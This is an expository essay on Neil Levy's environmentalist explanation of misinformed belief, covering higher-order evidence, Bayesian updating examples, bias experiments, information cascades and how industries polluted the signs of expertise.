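# Environmentalist explanations of misinformed belief: sound reasoning, polluted information

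## What the environmentalist explanation claims

The environmentalist explanation of misinformed belief is a position in social epistemology, the philosophical study of how people gain knowledge from one another. It holds that people who reject well-supported findings, such as those about climate change or vaccines, do so mainly because of the information that reaches them, and that most of them reason soundly from it. "Environmentalist" refers to the epistemic environment, meaning the sources, institutions, messages and cues from which people form their beliefs. The fullest statement of the position is the philosopher Neil Levy's *Bad Beliefs* (2022).

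Levy illustrates the environmentalist explanation with a traveller in a foreign city who picks up a map at the tourist office, reads it correctly, follows it, and gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it. The traveller took his information from a sensible place and used it properly, but the map was wrong. Levy proposes that people who deny climate change or refuse vaccines are, in the central cases, in much the same position.

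The traveller is beyond criticism only if he had no grounds to suspect tampering. If the pranksters had redrawn the streets in crayon, he would still be lost because of them, but he would also have been careless to trust the map. Much of the argument over Levy's view is about whether misinformed people have similar grounds to suspect their information.

### Bad beliefs and false beliefs

Levy calls the beliefs he wants to explain "bad beliefs". A belief is bad in his sense if (a) it conflicts with what the relevant epistemic authorities believe, and (b) the person holds it even though the public has ready access either to the evidence for a more accurate belief or to the fact that the authorities believe as they do. The authorities are the people and institutions widely recognized as best placed to answer the question, such as scientists on evolution and historians on the Holocaust. The second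 alternative in (b) is easy to meet. It is enough that anyone who looked could learn that climate scientists think the planet is warming and that humans are the cause, even if the person could not find or follow a climate model.

A belief can be false without being bad in Levy's sense. He is an atheist, so he thinks theists are mistaken, but he does not count them as bad believers, because he thinks a thoughtful person who knows the evidence on both sides can reasonably conclude that God exists. A bad belief could also be true, if the evidence as a whole happened to point the wrong way, although Levy's main examples are false.

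Levy offers this description of bad beliefs to pick out a set of cases, and he asks philosophers to hold back their counterexamples. He keeps it loose because he wants to leave open whether a person might be justified in holding a bad belief, given the evidence available to them. If he had defined bad beliefs as irrational, the main claim of his book would have been a contradiction.

The wording has since changed slightly. Levy (2023), in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, not Our Attitude Toward Truth, that Matters*, says that beliefs are bad when they conflict with the "actually reliable" opinion of epistemic authorities. The two versions differ when the recognized authorities are unreliable. In many societies and for most of history, as Levy notes in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025), deferring to medical authorities did not bring people closer to the truth about treatments.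 Someone who knew that doctors endorsed a useless remedy but rejected it anyway would have held a bad belief under the earlier wording but not under the later one. For climate change, evolution and vaccines, the two versions agree.

The explanation applies only to what people believe, which is not always what they say. Some people tell pollsters that world leaders are lizards in human form, but Levy doubts that many of them believe it. He explains such answers in other ways, for instance as jokes at the pollster's expense.

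### What the believer has to go on

How could someone be reasonable in rejecting a finding when the evidence for it is overwhelming? Levy's answer depends on two distinctions about evidence.

First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true. For global warming, it includes temperature records and the physics linking carbon dioxide to temperature. Higher-order evidence is evidence about evidence, such as who accepts the claim, how reliable they are, and whether the people who have looked into it agree. Most people have almost no first-order evidence about the climate that they could assess competently, but they have a great deal of higher-order evidence. They know what their newspaper reports, what the politicians they trust say, and what their neighbours seem to think.

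Philosophers mostly use "higher-order evidence" more narrowly than Levy does, for evidence about how well a person has handled the evidence they already have. In a standard case, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill and get different answers, which gives each of them a reason to suspect their own arithmetic. Levy also applies the term when a person has no other evidence. If a friend recommends a restaurant you have never heard of, the recommendation is evidence that your friend has evidence that the food is good. In *Response to Commentators*, a reply to a symposium on the book, Levy concedes that this usage is non-standard and needs a defence. He argues that such a recommendation is still evidence about evidence, only someone else's. The label seems to matter little to his case, which depends on the word of others being real evidence and on a person being able to have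 plenty of it on a subject they have never studied.

The other distinction is between the evidence available to the believer and all the evidence there is. Levy illustrates this with two detectives, one in the book and one in the 2023 article. One detective decides out of prejudice that a suspect is guilty, and a forensic report she has not read shows that he is. Her belief fits the total evidence but is still badly formed. The other detective arrests an innocent man because the real criminal has planted evidence against him. He is wrong but has done nothing foolish. Bad beliefs conflict with the total evidence, but Levy thinks they are usually reasonable given the evidence the believer has. A climate sceptic's view conflicts with the temperature record, but it may fit quite well with what everyone the sceptic trusts has told him.

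In the 2025 article, Levy locates the mistake in false "background beliefs about who is reliable", which he says are not the believer's fault. This case is less clear than the traveller's because a belief about whom to trust, unlike a map, is in the believer's head, and the believer formed it somehow. To count it as a bad input, Levy needs it to have come from sound reasoning on earlier misleading evidence, or at least from no failing of the believer's. If it came from wishful thinking or prejudice, the fault was in the believer's reasoning at an earlier stage.

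### Three claims in one

The position really contains three claims, and people often run them together.

- The causal claim is that misleading inputs are the main thing producing the error. Give the same people better inputs and most of them would believe better.
- The evaluative claim is that the believers are rational. Levy means this in a strong sense: their minds respond to evidence appropriately and "as evidence", roughly as probability theory says they should. He does not just mean that they use shortcuts that tend to work.
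- The practical claim is that anyone who wants fewer bad beliefs should repair the environment first, ahead of teaching critical thinking or trying to improve people's intellectual character.

Levy holds all three claims, with some hedging (bad beliefs arise this way "very significantly, at any rate"). The similar terms make the claims easy to confuse. In his 2025 reply to critics, he uses "epistemic environmentalism" for the practical claim alone, while the environmentalist explanation consists of the other two.

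The crayon map shows that the causal claim can be true and the evaluative one false. The tampering explains why the traveller is lost, but he should have noticed it. The evaluative claim can also fail without anyone reasoning badly. The philosopher Stephen Gadsby, in an article also titled *Bad Beliefs*, argues that many of the automatic processes behind such beliefs are arational, meaning that they do not respond to evidence as evidence but break no rule of reasoning either. One of his examples is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeated. If Gadsby is right about the effect, an environment full of repeated falsehoods could mislead people who had not, in the relevant sense, reasoned at all. Levy replies that the effect looks rational to him, since a claim with more sources is more likely to be true and familiarity is a rough sign of how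 many sources a claim has. His reply seems stronger when forty different people repeat a claim than when one advertisement runs forty times.

The practical claim can also hold without the evaluative one. If the tourist office found that half of its lost visitors had crayon maps and should have known better, it should probably still reprint the maps. A reprint helps every visitor, careful or careless, while a class on spotting bad maps helps only those who attend and remember it. The case for reprinting depends on what each measure costs and how much good it does, and hardly at all on how much the visitors are to blame. Simpson and Handfield (2025) take this position about beliefs in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*. They accept the practical claim, reject the evaluative one and deny that either entails the other.

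The evaluative claim gives some support to the practical one. Levy argues that if people already judge their sources about as well as anyone could expect, lessons in judging sources have little left to improve. But he does not say that such lessons are worthless, and in his response to the symposium he describes himself as "deeply pessimistic" that even well-designed repairs to the environment will make much difference. His pessimism is consistent with the practical claim, which ranks one kind of effort above another, because the better of the two might still not achieve very much.

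The claims also require different kinds of evidence. An experiment that changes what people hear and then measures what they believe tests the causal claim. It cannot settle the evaluative claim on its own, because a gullible person and a careful one may both change their minds when the message changes. Choosing between remedies requires studies that compare their effects.

### Where the idea came from

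The practical claim had advocates before *Bad Beliefs* appeared. In *Epistemic environmentalism*, the philosopher Shane Ryan (2018) set out a framework of that name for applied work on knowledge and proposed a public register of epistemic polluters. In an Irish Times interview, *How do we create the right ‘environment’ for public debate?*, Ryan said the state should take an interest in the epistemic environment for the same sort of reasons that it takes an interest in clean air. On his account, an epistemic environment is healthy when knowledge is generally available to people or gets passed on to them. His argument starts from the value of knowledge and does not require that misinformed people be rational.

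Levy was working on epistemic pollution at about the same time. In a 2018 paper on health, he argued that it is unreasonable to ask ordinary people to take responsibility for their own healthy choices while the signs of which experts to trust are so unreliable. But in the acknowledgments to *Bad Beliefs*, he recalls that he set out to write a book that explained bad beliefs by the ways in which people fall short of rationality. He changed his mind during months of lockdown, first in Britain and then in Australia, and came to think that rational people form such beliefs by responding appropriately to their evidence. He now sees the earlier papers as groping towards this view. Levy apparently worried a good deal about epistemic pollution before he was convinced that its victims reason well, which suggests that a person can hold the first view without the second.

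Ryan and Levy care about the environment because of what it does to people's beliefs. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024), in *Environmental epistemology*, go further and propose that philosophers evaluate environments in their own right. When critics complain that Facebook makes it easy for misinformation to spread, they are criticizing an environment, not accusing Facebook of being irrational or holding false beliefs. Amico-Korby and colleagues compare this with judging a house. A house without a working bathroom is a bad house, even if the bathroom is missing because lightning started a fire and the architect did nothing wrong.

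Amico-Korby and colleagues describe two kinds of norm for environments. Specific norms come from what an environment is for. A school for car mechanics should teach the skills of the trade, so it is a worse school if it fails to vet its teachers or plays loud music over the lessons. A student there may learn nothing even though neither student nor teacher is at fault, as with the traveller. General norms apply to every environment, whatever its purpose. Amico-Korby and colleagues argue that there must be some, because a centre for converting people to a cult might do its job perfectly and still not be epistemically healthy. Their extreme case is the brain in a vat, a thought experiment in which a computer gives a disembodied brain the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain can respond faultlessly to its evidence and still be wrong about nearly everything. They therefore propose a candidate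 norm that any environment with the function of massively deceiving its human occupants is unhealthy.

That norm is fairly safe, but it applies to few real environments, because few have mass deception as their function. A social media platform exists for other purposes, and falsehoods spread on it along with everything else. Judging one therefore requires stricter norms, which the 2024 paper mostly leaves for later. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks discuss platform design in a separate paper.

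Their account also complicates the question of blame. They judge an environment by how well it suits the creatures that live in it, so an environment that is unhealthy for humans might be healthy for beings who were better at spotting fakes. If that is right, blaming bad information and blaming the person for not checking it carefully can be two ways of describing the same mismatch between person and environment. We need some idea of how much care it is fair to expect of a person to choose between them.

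The two main rivals to the environmentalist explanation trace false beliefs to the believer. On the first, people hold false beliefs because the beliefs serve their interests. The philosopher Dan Williams, as Levy summarizes him, holds that this happens when being wrong does a person little harm and the incentives for bias are strong. On the second, people hold false beliefs because they think badly, through laziness, bias or an epistemic vice such as closed-mindedness.

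## Why trusting an unreliable source can be rational

Levy's argument that a misinformed person may have reasoned without a mistake comes down to five steps.

1. Laypeople cannot assess the first-order evidence on questions such as climate change or vaccine safety.
2. What other people believe is real evidence on those questions, so someone who cannot judge the science still has something to reason from.
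3. People do not accept this evidence wholesale. They give more weight to sources that seem competent and well disposed towards them, and to claims that seem plausible.
4. This filtering relies on beliefs about who is competent and who means well, and a person can hold false beliefs of that kind through no fault of their own.
5. Someone whose trusted sources are wrong can therefore weigh everything correctly and still end up with a false belief.

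Few people would dispute the first step for laypeople, but Levy also applies it to scientists, who depend on colleagues and instruments for nearly everything outside their own specialism. In 1985 a team from the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer. Other scientists were sceptical, partly because the accepted theory ruled out such a rapid loss and partly because data from a NASA satellite showed nothing unusual. The satellite had picked up the low readings, but its software had removed them as outliers. Many scientists who used the data did not know that the software corrected it. It would be odd to call them irrational for being wrong about the ozone.

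The second step depends on when one person's belief is evidence for another. Roughly, it is evidence if the first person would be more likely to hold the belief if it were true than if it were false. A neighbour's opinion of a local restaurant easily meets this condition, but their opinion about the climate meets it only if it comes, directly or through any number of other people, from someone who has studied the climate.

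The filtering in the third step is called epistemic vigilance, the ordinary human capacity to check whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. In his 2025 article, Levy describes it as a set of automatic mechanisms that probably evolved and that people normally acquire as they grow up. Children and adults discount informants who have been wrong before or have treated them badly. They are also wary of outsiders and of claims that contradict what most people around them think. Levy considers this sensible, because a majority is more often right than a lone dissenter and an enemy has more reason to mislead you than a friend.

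### The conservative who doubts climate science

Levy applies the argument mainly to American conservatives who doubt that climate change is a serious problem. Such a person has friends who are not worried about the climate. The politicians she admires dismiss the subject, and so do the apparent experts she sees on Fox News. She can even learn something from how her neighbours live, Levy argues, because people who believed in a coming catastrophe would presumably behave differently.

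She also hears that climate scientists disagree with her friends, but the scientists do badly on her check for goodwill. In a 2017 Pew survey that Levy cites, 58 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican said colleges and universities had a negative effect on the country, compared with 19 per cent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Levy adds in the 2023 article that conservatives who associate universities with the left are increasingly right to do so. He suspects a feedback loop in which conservative distrust keeps conservatives out of academic careers and pushes the remaining academics further from conservatism. The conservative then looks for other people who seem to know about the climate and share her values.

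Levy (2019) argued in *Due deference to denialism* that once a debate becomes deeply political, merely asserting a claim can mark the speaker as unreliable. When a scientist warns about emissions, a listener may take the scientist for a member of the other party, and so trust both the scientist and the warning less.

Levy defended trust in one's own side mainly on the ground that people on our own side are less likely to exploit us. In *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) objects that trust requires competence as well as goodwill, and that people like me may wish me well but know nothing about the subject. In his response to the symposium, Levy answers that the conservative sees her friends as part of a network that includes politicians and news outlets, not as climatologists. She has good reason, he says, to believe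 that these politicians and outlets hear from genuine experts. She would lose confidence if the share of doubters around her began to fall, or if an expert she trusted came to disagree with her side.

Levy describes one Republican who did come to accept climate science. Bob Inglis credits his change of mind partly to visits he made as a congressman to American bases in the Antarctic, where scientists showed him their evidence. Levy grants that the evidence mattered but suspects it also mattered that Inglis came to trust the scientists by living alongside them. One case is not enough to separate the two influences, but the scientists made more of an impression on Inglis once he knew them personally, which fits Levy's account.

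Some philosophers doubt that vigilance can explain all of this. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, argues that people sometimes accept discredited views because it helps them get along with others who hold them. Levy concedes that the wish to belong is powerful, but notes that people under social pressure often go along outwardly without changing their minds. He also thinks some of the cues De Cruz treats as social are really evidence. For instance, an accent that marks a speaker as one of us is a rough sign of whether the speaker means us well.

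### Ann and Ben

Levy calls the reasoning in all this "roughly" Bayesian. Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and in terms of odds it reads:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. If it equals 1, the evidence was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds should not change. In Levy's terms, a claim's plausibility sets the old odds, and the speaker's competence and goodwill determine the fraction.

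Suppose Ann and Ben each initially give a probability of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) to the claim that global warming is serious. Both then hear a scientific body say that it is serious and a commentator say that it is not. They differ only in what they believe about the two sources.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the body says warming is serious, if it is | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the body says warming is serious, if it is not | 0.85 | 0.10 |
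| Chance that the commentator denies it, if it is serious | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Chance that the commentator denies it, if it is not | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Ann thinks the scientific body would raise the alarm almost regardless of the facts. She trusts the commentator much more, because she thinks the commentator would seldom deny a real danger. Ben's opinions of the two are roughly the reverse.

For Ann, the body's statement is worth 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, which moves her from 0.50 to 0.51. The commentator's denial is worth 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.23. For Ben, the body's statement is worth 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, and the commentator's denial is worth about 0.94. His odds come to nearly 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. (Multiplying the fractions like this assumes that neither speaker copies or reacts to the other.)

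Ann and Ben have heard the same two messages and applied the same rule correctly, yet they now disagree sharply. Ann took the scientists' statement into account but gave it very little weight, which is all it deserves if her view of them is right.

Ann is open to persuasion, but mainly by people she trusts. If ten independent scientific bodies had spoken instead of one, and she had assigned them all the same figures, her probability that warming is serious would still be only about 0.34. If the commentator had said that warming was serious, it would have been about 0.74, assuming he always says either that it is or that it isn't.

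Ann's opinion of her sources stays fixed in this example, but real people revise theirs as they go. Suppose that Ann, whose belief in serious warming is now 0.23, hears from a second scientific body that she knows nothing about. She thinks it equally likely to be honest, with the figures that Ben assigned to the first body, or to be a campaigning group that would call warming serious regardless. If it says that warming is serious, then by Bayes' rule her belief should rise to about 0.35, while her confidence that the body is honest should fall from 0.5 to about 0.23. Levy described this effect in 2019. Because the statement lowers her trust in the body, its next statement will count for less.

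The arithmetic shows that a person like Ann is possible. It doesn't show that she had good grounds for the 0.85, or that people who doubt climate science are like her. If people's opinions generally shift in response to things that aren't evidence, there is little reason to suppose that they weigh their sources as carefully as Ann does.

### Bias experiments as hidden recommendations

In many psychology experiments, people seem to be swayed by irrelevant things, such as the wording of a choice or the order of names on a list. Levy replies that the experimenters have often overlooked some of the evidence they gave participants. He calls this evidence implicit testimony, meaning information that passes from one person to another without anyone asserting it.

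Levy's most convincing case is probably a study of lung specialists by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005). The researchers described a patient and asked some specialists whether they would order a CT scan, and 54 per cent said yes. They told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan but that it had not yet taken place, and 71 per cent let the order stand. Aberegg and colleagues considered the difference a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy disagrees. The specialists who had only the clinical facts split almost evenly, so the case was hard, and in a hard case another doctor's decision is some evidence about the right choice.

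Levy treats defaults in a similar way. Employees save more for retirement when their contract sets a higher default savings rate, and the usual explanation is that they are too lazy to change it. Levy cites research suggesting that people take a default to reflect expert opinion. He imagines a contract that by default puts 98 per cent of a $60,000 salary into a pension. Most of us would think whoever drew it up was incompetent, which suggests that we expect a default to be sensible advice.

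The same goes for framing, where people respond differently to a fact depending on its wording. Someone who thinks highly of a research team is more likely to cite its success rate than its failure rate. A listener who warms to the team after hearing the success rate is therefore responding to real evidence of the speaker's opinion, even though the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

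Ballot order is a harder case, because candidates gain a small advantage from appearing higher on the ballot paper even though most places draw the order by lot, so position carries no information about quality. Levy answers that order usually does carry information, as when a news bulletin begins with the most important story, and that voters treat a high position as a weak recommendation. He cites Pasek and colleagues (2014), who by his account found that order in California elections affected only voters who had no real preference or knew little about the candidates. This fits his explanation, since people should set aside a weak recommendation once they have anything better to go on.

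Indifference could also explain why ballot order affects votes, since a voter who does not care who wins might tick the first name. Levy admits that he knows of no direct evidence that voters read ballot order as he suggests. A similar problem arises with the finding that defaults and similar nudges influence people more when they are tired or distracted. Many psychologists see this as laziness. Levy is right that a tired person is temporarily less of an expert and should lean more on others, but his explanation and the usual one predict the same result, so the result does not favor either.

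In the third chapter of the book, Levy discusses experiments on political opinion. Shortly before a Swedish general election, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked members of the public to show how far they agreed with party policies by marking a 100-millimetre line. The researchers secretly moved some of the marks, by a median of 35.7 millimetres, and then asked people to explain their answers. Participants noticed only 22 per cent of the alterations. More than 90 per cent of participants defended at least one answer they had not given, and those who called themselves politically engaged were no better at spotting the changes.

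Levy concludes that people have only a sketchy record of their own opinions. When asked what they think, they work it out on the spot from whatever clues there are, including their own earlier answers. On this reading, the Swedes responded to evidence, since a mark on your own questionnaire is normally an excellent guide to what you thought two minutes ago. It is a much poorer guide to whether the policy is any good, because you have to assume that you had a decent reason for making the mark.

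In the other experiment, Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real draft peace proposal. Those who believed that Palestinian representatives had written it liked it significantly less than those who believed, correctly, that it came from the Israeli side. In a further experiment, Palestinians also rated a proposal lower because of its supposed author.

Negotiators choose terms that suit their own side, and an ordinary reader cannot foresee how every clause would work out, so it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a proposal from the opponent. But a reader who simply disliked the other side would also have rated the proposal lower. Maoz and colleagues measured how far opinions moved when the supposed author changed. They had no measure of how far opinions ought to have moved, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the readers were biased.

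### Copying what nobody understands

The book approaches deference through cultural evolution, in which practices and beliefs change over generations as people copy some and drop others. Levy's main lesson from this is that people who copy often do better than people who think for themselves. When the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food while crossing Australia, the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers then tried to make the cakes themselves, but they skipped a step the Yandruwandha used to remove toxins, which was roasting the seeds before grinding them. The only member of the party who survived had accepted further help.

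Corn is a less dramatic but perhaps better example. Indigenous Americans cooked it with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, which releases its niacin. Europeans adopted corn without this treatment, and many of them developed pellagra, a niacin deficiency disease that doctors did not correctly explain until the 1910s. The people who had used ash for centuries could often give no reason beyond custom.

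Humans seem built for this kind of copying. In an experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993), an adult pulled in sweets with a rake held the wrong way round, so that many slipped between the tines. Chimpanzees who saw this flipped the rake over and did better, while human children tended to copy the adult exactly. People do not copy everyone, though. Flynn and Smith (2012) found that adults also copied useless steps, but stopped when they learned that the demonstrator was a novice.

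All this shows that copying is useful, but not that the person who copies has weighed any evidence. The two are easy to confuse. A rule of thumb has what psychologists call ecological rationality if it works well in its usual setting, whether or not following it involves weighing evidence correctly. In Levy's example, if a benevolent God arranged for dice to pick good investments, investing by throwing dice would be ecologically rational. His evaluative claim requires deference to be more than ecologically rational.

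Simpson and Handfield accused Levy of conflating the two kinds of rationality. In his 2025 reply, Levy denies this but says he is partly to blame for the misreading because he gave cultural evolution so much prominence in his book. He now says that the discussion of cultural evolution is "not essential to my argument", which is "in essence, a conceptual one". He argues that once we count what other people tell us as evidence, much supposedly irrational belief turns out to be ordinary Bayesian reasoning. He had already made a similar retreat in answer to Dan Williams, who objected that the theory of cultural evolution Levy favoured implies that people are credulous. Levy disagreed, but suggested dropping the dispute between schools of cultural evolution, since he can rely on vigilance whichever school is right.

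The retreat is probably wise. Bad recipes make people ill fairly soon, so a community has some chance to abandon them. A false belief about the climate does almost no short-term harm to the person who holds it, and Levy accepts that his account depends on that harm being small. The success of copying recipes is therefore weak support for copying one's neighbours' views on carbon dioxide.

Even without cultural evolution, the argument is partly empirical. Reflection on the concept of evidence can establish that testimony counts as evidence, but the third step requires that people filter testimony well. That is a claim about human psychology, and it has to rest on the research into vigilance and on Levy's reading of the bias experiments.

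### Does "higher-order evidence" cover all this?

In the usual cases of higher-order evidence, such as the restaurant bill, a person gets a reason to doubt a conclusion she has already drawn. Dutilh Novaes observes that the laypeople Levy discusses mostly haven't drawn one, because they have too little first-order evidence or cannot interpret what they have.

She still accepts his use of the term. She says that it has no settled meaning in the literature, and that if a friend's disagreement about the bill counts, a friend's agreement should too. Levy accepts this argument but thinks it covers only some of his cases, because a person who hears a claim about something entirely new to her has no opinion for anyone to agree with. This is why he appeals to the restaurant recommendation.

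Dutilh Novaes also mentions a different classification, in which a person's testimony is first-order evidence and only the signs of the person's competence are higher-order evidence. Ann's calculation would give the same result under either classification, because Bayes' rule uses the probability that the commentator would say what he said, however we classify his statement.

Levy holds that making something prominent is a way of recommending it. Dutilh Novaes replies that a recommendation to pay attention is not the same as evidence that a claim is true. News media that relentlessly report crimes by immigrants can make such crimes very prominent even where they are rare, and so lead people to believe that immigrants are especially prone to crime. People also draw attention to things to condemn them. Levy concedes this last point and says that he should have distinguished between the different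 messages people can send by making something prominent.

By Bayes' rule, a claim's prominence is evidence for it only to the extent that the claim would have been less prominent if it were false. This is often true of the first restaurant on a list of recommendations, but much less often of a story that an editor chose because it would make people angry.

### When many voices repeat one source

The conservative is confident because nearly everyone she knows agrees with her. Such agreement can be evidence. If seven other people all get the same answer to a sum and yours is different, you should suspect your arithmetic. But this is true only if they each did the sum separately, and Dutilh Novaes points out that people in a closely connected group often don't form their beliefs independently.

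In the book, Levy describes how this can go badly wrong even when everyone is rational. One urn contains three red balls for every white one, and another contains three white balls for every red one. Players take turns to draw a ball from the same urn, look at it privately, put it back and announce a bet on which urn it is. Suppose the urn is the mostly white one, but the first two players both draw red, which has a one in sixteen chance. They both bet on the mostly red urn. The third player draws white. She infers two red draws from their bets and has seen only one white, so the odds still favour the mostly red urn by 3 to 1 and she bets on it too. Every later player will do the same, whatever colour they draw.

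Levy writes that the players grow more and more confident as the game goes on. If they were fully rational, the bets after the second would add nothing to their confidence, because each of those players would have bet on red in any case. Twenty matching bets are worth no more than two. (Levy notes that a group is less likely to fall into this trap if some of its members trust their own draw more than they should, so a few mildly irrational players can leave everyone better informed.)

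A second person's agreement adds no evidence if that person is what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, someone who repeats what a source says and would be just as likely to repeat it if it were false. Suppose Ann's confidence that warming is serious is 0.23 after hearing the commentator, and she then hears her neighbour deny it too. Her confidence should drop to about 0.08 if the neighbour formed his view independently and she considers him as reliable as the commentator, but it should stay at 0.23 if he merely repeats whatever the commentator says.

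Levy replies that pure reflectors are "vanishingly rare". People check both the plausibility of what they hear and the speaker, so each person who repeats a claim adds some evidence for it. Suppose that Ann's neighbour, having heard the commentator's denial, would repeat it with probability 0.8 if it were correct and 0.6 if it were not. Hearing him repeat it then gives Ann a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and her probability for the denied claim should fall to about 0.18. Five neighbours like him would lower it to about 0.07, provided that each judges the denial independently.

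But neighbours with similar backgrounds are likely to find the same things plausible. If they all apply the same test, then once one of them has passed the claim on, the others tell Ann nothing new. If she counts each of them as separate evidence, she becomes far too confident. Levy could say that she reasons correctly from a false belief about how her neighbours reached their opinions. She would then still be rational, but only if she had no reason to suspect that they all watch the same programme.

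His reply is also in tension with the first step of his argument. The neighbours make the denial more credible by passing it on only if they are more likely to pass it on when it is correct. But the argument began from the premise that laypeople cannot judge the science, so their sense of what is plausible about the climate should count for very little. They may be better at judging the commentator, by noticing whether he has been caught out before or has something to sell. The network would gain most from a member with independent access to the experts, such as a cousin who works on Antarctic ice, if the others were willing to believe her.

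## How an information environment is polluted

Epistemic vigilance protects people only if they can tell who is competent, which is hard on technical subjects. Suppose two people with scientific titles disagree about whether a vaccine is safe. Someone with no medical training cannot settle the matter by studying the vaccine, so she has to judge the two people. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem. Plato raised a version of it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

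Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. He separates an expert's esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which she may be able to check. An astronomer's calculations are esoteric, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The hope is that a novice can use what she can check as a guide to the rest. From Goldman and later writers, Levy collects five markers of expertise, the signs laypeople use to identify experts: credentials, track record, skill in argument, intellectual honesty, and agreement with the consensus of the field.

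In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply criteria like these to global warming. She also notes that surveys still show a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus. Levy agrees that these are the right criteria and thinks most people already use them, but he worries that people who want to pass for experts know them too.

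Epistemic pollution is anything that makes the signs of reliability a worse guide to actual reliability. Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the damage. Suppose that nine in ten reliable sources can point to a respectable-looking journal, and only one in twenty unreliable sources can. Seeing the journal should then multiply a reader's odds that the source is reliable by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. If unreliable sources start journals until six in ten have one, seeing a journal should multiply her odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5, so it helps her much less in finding reliable sources, even though they are as reliable as before.

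### Imitating the signs of expertise

The American tobacco industry worked out many of the methods. In December 1953, after newspapers had reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of six companies agreed to respond with research of their own. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under C. C. Little, a well-known geneticist. The committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell the story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The title comes from a 1969 industry memo that described doubt as "our product".

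Much of the research the tobacco industry paid for was sound. For instance, the industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The finding was important, but it also gave the companies a cause of lung cancer other than cigarettes to talk about. Levy points out that the money also bought them experts with real credentials who were friendly to the industry and willing to speak for it in public.

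Credentials therefore often appear on both sides of a lasting dispute. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who lent his name to such campaigns. Organizations can borrow authority too. A small number of right-wing paediatricians founded the American College of Pediatricians to promote their views. When it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people took this to be the profession's view, although the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics was far more favourable. Levy says the pollution comes from allowing or encouraging people to think that the College speaks for paediatricians in general. He does not object to the founding of such a body. Readers could have cleared up the confusion in a few minutes by looking up both organizations, but they would first have needed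 some reason to suspect that there were two.

A track record should be harder to fake, and sometimes it is. When American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had argued for the war, said that he would have a credibility problem if none turned up within five months. None did, as anyone could see. But few predictions are so easy to check. Climate scientists can say that temperatures have risen with carbon dioxide, as they predicted, but their opponents reply that official agencies tampered with the thermometer records. Levy gives the similar example of a car repair, after which customers can tell whether the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

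Goldman's idea of skill in argument goes beyond polish. If one expert has an answer to every objection and her rival has none, a novice can take this as a sign that the first knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Levy replies that a practised debater can have an answer to everything, whether or not the answers are good. Debaters can also use the Gish gallop, a trick named after a creationist, which involves making so many points so quickly that an opponent can reply to only a few. And some dissenters argue well because they know the subject. Levy says he can't assess the claims of Judith Curry, a climate scientist with a solid publication record who promotes doubt about the consensus. He finds the replies to her more convincing, but suspects this is partly because they come from his own side.

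Honesty does little to help novices decide whom to trust when each side accuses the other of dishonesty. In 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and bloggers seized on one in which a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Three inquiries found no scientific misconduct. That settled the matter for people who trusted the inquiries, but people who distrusted them thought scientists were protecting their colleagues. Andrew Wakefield, who alleged a link between a vaccine and autism, divides people in a similar way. British regulators struck him off the medical register for a long list of failings. People who trust the regulators take this as proof that he was dishonest, but those who distrust them see him as a martyr.

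Evidence of expert consensus can also be polluted. The IPCC, a United Nations panel, summarizes climate research. Opponents of the consensus set up the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, or NIPCC, and issued reports in the same format with the same sections. But dissenters often don't deny that most experts disagree with them. They say the agreement is worthless because scientists follow one another or shut out anyone who objects. Goldman had warned that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this warning is not true in general. Even so, a novice would have to know a field rather well to say how much its members ought to rely on each other. Scientists do so all the time, and an outsider can easily mistake this for herding.

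Levy's favourite example of the difficulty is Michael Behe, a biologist who defends "intelligent design" and whose own department posted a disclaimer about his views. We would expect the disclaimer if Behe's arguments were bad, but also if biologists closed ranks against dissenters, so it does little to help us tell which explanation is right.

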